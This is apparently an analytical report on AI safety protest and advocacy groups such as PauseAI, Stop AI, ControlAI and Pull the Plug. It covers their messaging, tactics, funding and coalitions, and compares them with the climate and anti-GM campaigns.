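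In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The second round's list included government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress did not act, and more local power over data centres. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of that group supported a binding international agreement.

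Campaigners may be able to win support for these policies without convincing anyone that AI could cause extinction. A pause was not on the list, and it would probably be harder to win support for one without that argument. People can see why a company should report even accidents they consider minor, but they need a much stronger reason to stop a whole industry from training larger models.

### The best-performing message may hide the main fear

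Campaigners who fear extinction from AI but talk about water are still saying something true, and some care about both. But the public's complaint can be resolved without addressing the campaigners' fear. If a data centre starts recycling its water and pays for its own electricity, its neighbours may be satisfied, while the company uses the building to train the same dangerous model.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on everyday harms will spread to larger ones. Chatbot-related suicides could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which might also help with catastrophic risks. They admit that action could stop at chatbot warnings or age restrictions, and age restrictions would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks out of a test.

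Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by connecting it with immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The two were physically connected, because burning less petrol reduces both smog and carbon emissions. Audits could link immediate harms to loss of control over AI if they covered both a chatbot's effect on children and its ability to escape human control, whereas AI's water use is much less closely connected to loss of control.

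Recruiting people through local complaints also risks losing their trust. They may feel misled if they find that the organisers mainly worry about superintelligence, especially if they think that danger is imaginary. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post about research into vivid messages, argues that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true. The Engagious script begins with jobs, data centres and children, but it at least goes on to say openly that AI could threaten humanity.

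Campaigners can also mislead themselves with a satisfying story about cause and effect. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), says that activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, and forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

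Message tests may also underestimate extinction warnings, because they measure typical people, while a small protest group needs a few hundred very committed ones. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 per week after the Hugging Face attack, and reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all". His warning was about extinction, but sign-ups may also have risen because he was an insider who had just resigned, or because PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

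Suppose that such a warning turns one person in 100,000 into a volunteer. If 30 million people hear it, the group gains 300 volunteers. A trial with 315 readers would probably find none, and its result might correctly show that the average reader was unmoved. An environmental message could still be the better choice for a petition, where each signature counts the same and signers don't have to attend meetings.

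### When radicals help or hurt moderates

Protest groups also have to choose tactics. A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than its moderate groups. Its effect is positive if it makes the moderates more popular or influential, and negative if it damages them.

A radical group can help moderates in at least two ways. People may see the moderates as more reasonable by comparison, and officials may prefer to negotiate with them because the alternative is more disruption. The radical group is likely to hurt moderates when people don't distinguish between the groups and blame all of them for one group's vandalism. Moderates then have to spend their interviews condemning the radicals instead of explaining their own demands.

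The social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the comparison effect in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

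Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. The Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

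The change of 2.6 percentage points is a net gain of about 37 people in the sample. Asking the same people twice makes a small change easier to detect, but the survey had no comparison group of Britons who hadn't heard about the protests. The United Nations climate conference was taking place in Egypt at the same time, and anyone who followed the news more closely that week could have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards environmental groups. The survey is reasonable evidence against a large backlash and weaker evidence that the motorway protest helped.

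Other experiments suggest that a tactic can damage the group that uses it while helping its cause. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* reports that people who learned about extreme climate protests identified less with the protesters and supported their group less. But in the second of two experiments, extreme protests also made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act. This inclination was only stated, and neither result shows that anyone joined a march.

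### Does the climate evidence apply to AI?

The comparison effect depends on people knowing that moderates exist. By 2022, Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century, and most people had an opinion about climate change before protesters climbed above the M25 motorway. AI groups have no such history, so for someone who has never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, the first report about either may determine how they see the whole movement. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI had to explain its link to a suspect who had merely posted on its forum.

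Protest could also be more useful for an unfamiliar cause, which has more to gain from publicity. A member of Pull the Plug interrupted an AI conference in London by giving a speech from a chair. Formosa Deportiva reports that a video of the speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram, though the group had only about 300 members. The likes show only that viewers enjoyed the video, though some may later join or change their minds.

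It is unclear which AI groups count as moderate. PauseAI rejects civil disobedience and looks moderate beside people who block office doors, but its demand is much stronger than anything most AI companies would accept. If protests make a milder position look reasonable, the main beneficiary could be an executive who wants to "pace" AI development. Protesters might see that as progress, or they might conclude that they had helped the companies avoid a pause. The hunger strikes of 2025 are also hard to classify as moderate or radical, because they were extreme for the strikers but disrupted almost nobody else.

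No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of AI protests. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by giving some people a news report about a peaceful PauseAI march, and others the same report with an added account of Stop AI blocking a door. They would then measure support for both groups and for a pause, and offer everyone a real petition and a chance to sign up for the next march. Telling some participants about the groups beforehand would show whether familiarity with them changes the results.

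Climate activists have already taken part in research of this kind outside survey panels. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion whose Facebook adverts reached more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The experiment compared an urgent instruction to attend local climate events with a polite invitation. An AI group could use the same method to compare adverts about extinction, jobs and data centres, and ask people at the door which advert had brought them.

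## How does AI advocacy differ in organisation from other causes?

Extinction Rebellion could test its adverts in three cities because it had local events to send people to. Few AI protest groups could run a test on that scale. Most are less than four years old and have little money, and many of their leaders came from AI research or related charities.

### The main groups

PauseAI has the widest reach, with campaign groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer, is its chief executive. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the international body has been a Dutch foundation with charitable status since February 2024, and its three board members are unpaid. Dutch foundations have no legal members, so PauseAI's volunteers can't vote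 out the board as trade union members could vote out their leaders. National chapters can add to the common positions but not contradict them, and the international body can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name but has its own management. Elmore, who runs it, explains in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that it is a separate legal entity. The two organisations cooperate only informally, but most people have no reason to know this, so a mistake by one can damage the reputation of both.

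Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, fell out with PauseAI over tactics. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI as saying that its leaders would not let the two men carry out illegal direct action. This is only PauseAI's account, but it fits Stop AI's later blockades of OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens the approach to Extinction Rebellion's.

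PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, though PauseAI organised one protest with Kirchner in 2024. Outsiders easily miss such distinctions. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who would destroy technology by force.

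ControlAI, founded in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, mostly lobbies politicians. In Britain it has persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. It also buys advertising, and once hired a blimp to fly over the Bletchley summit, but it holds no demonstrations.

Pull the Plug has the closest ties to climate activism. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, started it around the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Its members disrupt industry events. In autumn 2026 a few unfurled a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, told the Guardian that she had joined after the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

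| Group | Form and leadership | Main demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation with national chapters, run by Maxime Fournes | A temporary pause, secured by treaty | Lawful protests, and volunteers who lobby politicians |
| PauseAI US | Separate American charity, run by Holly Elmore | A pause | Lawful protests and meetings with congressional offices |
| Stop AI | Small San Francisco Bay Area group that elected Matthew Hall as leader in 2025 | A permanent ban | Non-violent civil disobedience |
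| ControlAI | Professional campaign, an offshoot of Conjecture | Stronger safeguards on advanced AI | Lobbying and advertising |
| Stop the AI Race | Campaign started by Michaël Trazzi | First a conditional pause, later a treaty banning superintelligence | Marches and rallies |
| Pull the Plug | British campaign started by Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disruption of events |
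| QuitGPT | Consumer boycott | People should stop paying for ChatGPT | Cancelled subscriptions |

QuitGPT needs the least organisation, because people can cancel a subscription without joining a branch or attending a meeting. That makes the boycott easy to spread but hard to measure, since people who promise to cancel may not do it and only OpenAI knows how many paying customers it loses.

### Small budgets and self-reported numbers

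PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between its founding and mid-2026, or roughly $200,000 a year, on work in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US had more money for one country. It reported 2024 revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000 to the American tax authorities, according to Lucido Data's *PAUSEAI US*. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US (*PauseAI US*, 2026), equal to about 70 per cent of the group's 2024 revenue.

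PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI's international body had funded it but promised money only until the end of June 2026, and PauseAI UK told potential donors that it could cover about three months of minimal spending. The international body expected to run out of money in October, until a donation gave it about two more months. PauseAI was looking for money to pay its staff in the same season that the break-ins and Coxon's warning brought it a record number of volunteers.

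Most membership figures come from the groups themselves. PauseAI claims thousands of supporters and volunteers, which could include both people who work for it full time and people who once joined its online forum. Pull the Plug's organisers say it has about 300 members and the backing of an anonymous funder in the AI industry. The Croatian report *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, from srednja.hr, repeats both claims from the Guardian, so it isn't independent confirmation. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* repeats ControlAI's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians support it. That claim is easier to check, because politicians sign statements under their own names.

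The tax return and grant figures are the most reliable. PauseAI US filled in the return itself, but a false return can bring legal penalties, and the grant figure comes from the donor.

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, and it imagines a future march of a million people. Growing to that size from the 300 who marched in February 2026 would take almost 12 doublings, or nearly seven years at that rate. PauseAI UK doesn't expect to wait that long. It hopes that an AI disaster short of extinction will frighten millions of people at once, and that the group will have enough trained volunteers by then to organise them.

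### Insiders came before protesters

In many causes, protest comes first and offices, lobbyists and research departments come later. AI advocacy developed in roughly the opposite order. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000, more than two decades before PauseAI's first protest. Large donations followed, many from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement's biggest funder of AI safety work was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By 2023, Open Philanthropy was helping to fund staff for several of the American senators leading on AI.

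Insider advocacy seeks change through lobbying, expert advice or work inside companies and government. Transformer credits it with some results, including parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Campaigners who want a mass movement argue that pressure from voters would have made such reversals politically riskier.

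PauseAI supports this argument with a story from Brussels, where a member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but couldn't act without public support. She already had reasons from experts but lacked constituents who would notice how she voted. One conversation can't show how legislators generally behave, and a politician may mention voters to avoid making a promise. Still, a volunteer in Australia heard something similar from an MP's staff, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

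Many protest leaders came from the same circles as the insiders. Elmore says in *AMA* that she organised for effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and later researched wild animal welfare. Her organising director, Felix De Simone, had run a climate canvassing campaign and an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is an AI safety researcher, and Trazzi used to be one.

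This background probably favours the technical and policy framings. People who have spent years studying how training goes wrong tend to describe AI risk as a gap in knowledge. They often have friends at AI companies, which makes it awkward to call executives wrongdoers. Charitable money also comes with limits. American law restricts how much a tax-exempt charity can lobby and bars it from supporting candidates, and Elmore says many of the usual charitable sources won't fund a political organisation like hers. A research grant is simpler to give and less embarrassing for the funder if something goes wrong.

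The early slogans show the same habits of thought. One was "10% chance of extinction is too high", which states a probability and blames nobody. Some campaigners blamed "Moloch", their nickname for situations in which everyone acts sensibly and the result is terrible for everyone. Opponents of GM crops, by contrast, called Monsanto "Monsatan", which is cruder but makes it immediately clear who is supposed to be at fault.

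Temperament may matter too. Elmore has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", which Transformer cites as her explanation for PauseAI US's small crowds. If she is right, the people easiest to convince of the danger have been especially difficult to recruit for protests.

Advocates' backgrounds don't fully determine how they frame AI risk, and some of the sharpest protest framing comes from people who know the insiders well and have fallen out with them. Trazzi went on hunger strike outside a company's office despite his years in AI research. ControlAI's plan includes more than 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy. Elmore has become more critical of the effective altruists she once worked with, and a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse a speaker with ties to Anthropic.

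### When established organisations create protest groups

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the established safety organisation that published the 2023 extinction statement, began helping to build popular campaigns. It lent start-up money to Humans First, an American group that campaigns against data centres and calls itself a conservative movement. The group's first employees included staff from the Center. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Townhall, 2026) reports these details, crediting NBC News for the loan and Fox News for the employment records. Townhall is a conservative outlet hostile to the campaign, and it argues that the involvement of some Green Party members proves the conservative label is a lie. But Humans First began as a bipartisan project and its public face, Amy Kremer, is a right-wing activist, so the evidence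 fits an awkward cross-party campaign at least as well.

Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, launched on 28 August with veterans of two climate organisations, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable offered student organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors on its public pages.

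Protos quotes the accusation that the walkout at more than 100 colleges is astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign presented as a spontaneous one. Paid organisers alone are weak evidence of that, because a walkout this large takes a lot of work, and trade unions and environmental groups also employ organisers. The undisclosed donors are a better reason for suspicion, because students who can't find out who funds a protest can't judge whether the funders share their aims.

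Established organisations also take a risk when they hire outspoken campaigners. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the host of a podcast about extinction, as its director of public engagement in 2025. It parted with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had said that burning down AI laboratories was the proper reaction to the danger. A non-profit that needs access to ministers and companies can't easily employ someone who talks like that, even if he is good at reaching the public.

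Some of the press that covers these groups shares their funders. Transformer, one of the few publications to describe the groups in detail, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.

### Climate activism and the campaign against GM crops

| | AI advocacy | Climate activism | European anti-GM campaign | Opposition to data centres |
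|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed now | People hurt by existing products; nobody yet by superintelligence | People hit by heat, floods and drought | Nobody clearly, though many feared for health and wildlife | Neighbours, through noise, water use or power bills |
| Existing membership bodies | Few, mainly unions and artists' groups | Environmental organisations, churches, student groups | Environmental, consumer, farming and religious groups | Residents' and environmental groups |
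| Local branches | Small and recent | Common in many countries | Mostly those of existing organisations | The campaign itself is local |
| Funding | A few large donors, technology insiders, small gifts | Subscriptions, foundations, wealthy donors | Mostly the income of existing organisations | Mostly volunteers and small gifts |
| Main targets | A few companies, and national governments | Governments and fossil fuel companies | Supermarkets, seed companies, national governments | Planning boards, councils, utilities |
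| Ties to parties | Individual politicians | Green parties and much of the left | Green parties, some in government | Varies from place to place |

Climate campaigners built their organisations over decades. When Greta Thunberg began her protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, scientists had been warning about climate change for years and grassroots groups already existed to spread her example. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes five things that Social Change Lab thinks a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story, resources and political opportunities. In June 2025 the Lab judged the AI safety movement weak on most of them. The events of 2026 have since provided a trigger and probably some political openings, but AI campaigners still lack the decades of organising that climate campaigners had behind them.

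Climate groups share the goal of reducing warming, but AI groups have no common goal by which to judge progress. Suing an oil company and campaigning for bus lanes both count as progress on climate. A court victory for illustrators over copyright does little for someone worried about losing control of AI, unless it also makes training more difficult.

De Simone told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same fate "at all costs". For now, they have support from individual politicians in several parties, including about 60 in Britain who signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025. They have no equivalent of a Green party, which would lose its reason to exist if it gave up on the environment.

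The European campaign against GM crops is a more encouraging precedent, because it won quickly against rich companies and without huge marches. It went through three stages:

1. Public opinion changed. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, in the same month as the alarm over mad cow disease, and news of Dolly the cloned sheep came the next February. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with GM food, but both made people uneasy about tampering with nature.
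2. Governments and shops changed course. From 1997, several countries banned crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth and others put pressure on supermarkets. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big European chains followed by the spring of 1999.
3. Europe followed. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop approvals across the EU for several years.

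Activists also destroyed experimental fields, often in secret. One British wheat trial needed £180,000 of extra security, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

AI campaigners like the precedent of the campaign against GM crops because the starting points look alike. Both technologies were new, profitable and backed by powerful companies, and GM crops became unpopular without causing any disaster. The comparison suggests that a small protest group can succeed if the public already has doubts and a frightening event occurs, but it is much less useful as a guide to winning an AI pause.

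The most important difference between AI advocacy and the campaign against GM crops is how much a national ban can achieve. A country could keep GM maize out of its own fields and shops whatever its neighbours did, so each ban gave voters what they had asked for. A country that bans a chatbot doesn't stop a company in California from training the next model, and a border would offer little protection if that model escaped human control. National bans on GM crops added up to a European moratorium, but bans on using AI would add up to a pause only if they cost developers enough money, or if the countries where companies train their models joined in.

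AI has no real equivalent of the supermarkets in the campaign against GM food. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients cheaply because shoppers got almost nothing from them, whereas many people like their chatbots and use them daily. When the comparison with GM food became popular in 2023, its supporters also thought boycotts would fail because AI laboratories weren't building models for short-term profit. That argument has weakened as AI companies have come to depend on paying customers and shareholders. A boycott like QuitGPT now threatens revenue that executives care about, though a subscriber who switches to a rival product does nothing to slow the industry.

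The political setting also differs. GM crops were never a contest between great powers, so ministers could not argue, as they can with AI, that a ban would hand victory to China. Green parties also sat in several European governments at the time. The lobby opposing AI campaigners may be bigger than the one GM campaigners defeated. Biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or more than $20 million a year, while Leading the Future, a group of political funds that supports AI-friendly candidates, started in August 2025 with over $100 million.

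Protesters can stop a technology even when their main fear is mistaken, as the campaign against GM foods shows. The scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are safe to eat. AI campaigners have more specialists on their side than the GM campaigners had, including some who work at AI companies. This helps their credibility but gives them an unusual problem, because tactics that would not have lost Greenpeace any support at Monsanto could drive away AI campaigners' sympathisers at OpenAI.

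### Do opponents of data centres belong to an AI movement?

Opposition to data centres starts with the land, water or electricity that a particular site needs, and residents can target a planning decision. They don't need a view on whether AI could become uncontrollable, or even whether chatbots are useful.

Local opposition was growing well before the 2026 break-ins. Data Center Watch, which tracks it in the United States, found a "sharp escalation" in the second quarter of 2025, as quoted in Transformer's guide, with local groups increasingly coordinating. Local victories, such as San Francisco's temporary halt to construction, can't simply be added together, because their effects on AI differ. Neighbours may celebrate whether a developer cancels a project, delays it for a year or moves it to the next county, but only cancellation reduces the computing power available for AI, and only if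 nobody builds a replacement.

The few statements from participants suggest that many don't see AI as the main issue. An Illinois Green candidate who organised one of the Humans First protests called data centres a "cross-partisan problem" and said the ecological damage alone was enough reason to oppose them. At another protest, in Gilroy, California, people brought signs against the immigration authorities. Humans First had tried to turn this discontent into a movement about who controls the future of AI, but a Fox News review of footage from five of its July protests found them sparsely attended. Five protests out of a national series are not a fair sample, especially if a critic picked them. Even so, people who protest against a data centre near their homes may have little interest in a national organisation that wants to use their cause for its own campaign.

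Some campaigners connect opposition to data centres with opposition to AI. Global Action Plan, a British environmental group, coordinated demonstrations against data centres across the country on the weekend of the February 2026 march in London, and Transformer reports that the march's organisers counted Global Action Plan among their supporters. The link may be stronger among organisers and committed activists than among residents who attend one planning meeting, and an organisation that counts every such resident as an opponent of AI would be mistaken.

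### The dispute over coalitions

AI groups could increase their numbers by marching with people who have other complaints. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks they should learn from the variety of the climate movement, and suggests that groups with different concerns could meet regularly until they find a common aim. De Simone welcomes people to PauseAI US whatever their worry, as long as they agree with its proposed solution. On this view, a pause can unite an illustrator and a person afraid of extinction, since both can want companies to stop training larger models.

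Others expect the larger partner to take over. The writer Anton Leicht told campaigners in September 2025 that a popular AI movement would probably be captured by simplistic messages and end up supporting unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, thinks safety campaigners would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the subject. His example is the water use of data centres, where the two sides can't agree on the facts.

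Some campaigners also fear that their movement will gather public anger and more skilled politicians will then decide what to do with it. If campaigners won a treaty against dangerous AI research, for example, the companies might persuade negotiators to exempt an approved "safety" consortium, run by the companies themselves, and carry on with less competition than before. These campaigners point to the American railways, which arguably took a commission meant to restrain them and turned it to their own advantage. PauseAI responds by being specific about what it wants, so that supporters notice when someone offers them less.

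The London alliance between PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned mostly with existing harms, is a small test of these predictions. It would have seemed unlikely in 2023, at the height of the dispute over whether focusing on extinction risk distracted from those harms.

The joint march with Pull the Plug drew about 300 people, compared with about 60, on the higher estimate, at PauseAI's London protest the previous summer. PauseAI UK says the two groups were equally represented, which would mean about 150 people each. If these figures are right, PauseAI's own turnout more than doubled, and Pull the Plug supplied roughly 150 of the 240 extra marchers. This split is approximate, because some people belonged to neither group and others may have come only because they expected a big march.

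The march kept its official demand that company heads publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described in its press release as the first step towards binding international regulation. But the partners' longer-term aims are less compatible than they seem. The climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, on its page about the march, *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES*, describes Pull the Plug's aim as letting ordinary people have a real say in how AI is used. A citizens' assembly could vote to pause AI or to carry on with better copyright rules. Either vote would achieve Pull the Plug's aim, but only a vote to pause would achieve PauseAI's.

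Whether marchers influenced each other is disputed. PauseAI later wrote that, at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of current harms reached the demand for a pause by themselves. A participant contradicted this. By his account, people sat at tables of about eight and described their worries, which somebody combined into one long list. Extinction was on it because several people had arrived already believing in it, and he doubted that anyone had changed their mind. He also complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction. Transformer reported that other PauseAI leaders did speak about it that day, so evidently a marcher could miss that message.

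The alliance hasn't produced a lasting joint organisation. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* names only PauseAI UK as the organiser of the November march, and Pull the Plug planned its own march for December. PauseAI still drew hundreds without its partner, but September's alarming news may also have drawn people, so it's impossible to tell how many came because of the earlier alliance. So far the London case supports Rogers on numbers and offers little evidence for Leicht's argument about capture. It also somewhat supports Nguyen's doubts about a shared understanding, because working together for a day doesn't seem to have created one.

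Avoiding coalitions wouldn't remove the problem. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. His chapter accepts them, but steers its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. PauseAI UK relies partly on its name, which commits it to a pause whatever its newest volunteers care about most. Pull the Plug's name gives it more freedom because its members can disagree about what should be shut down.
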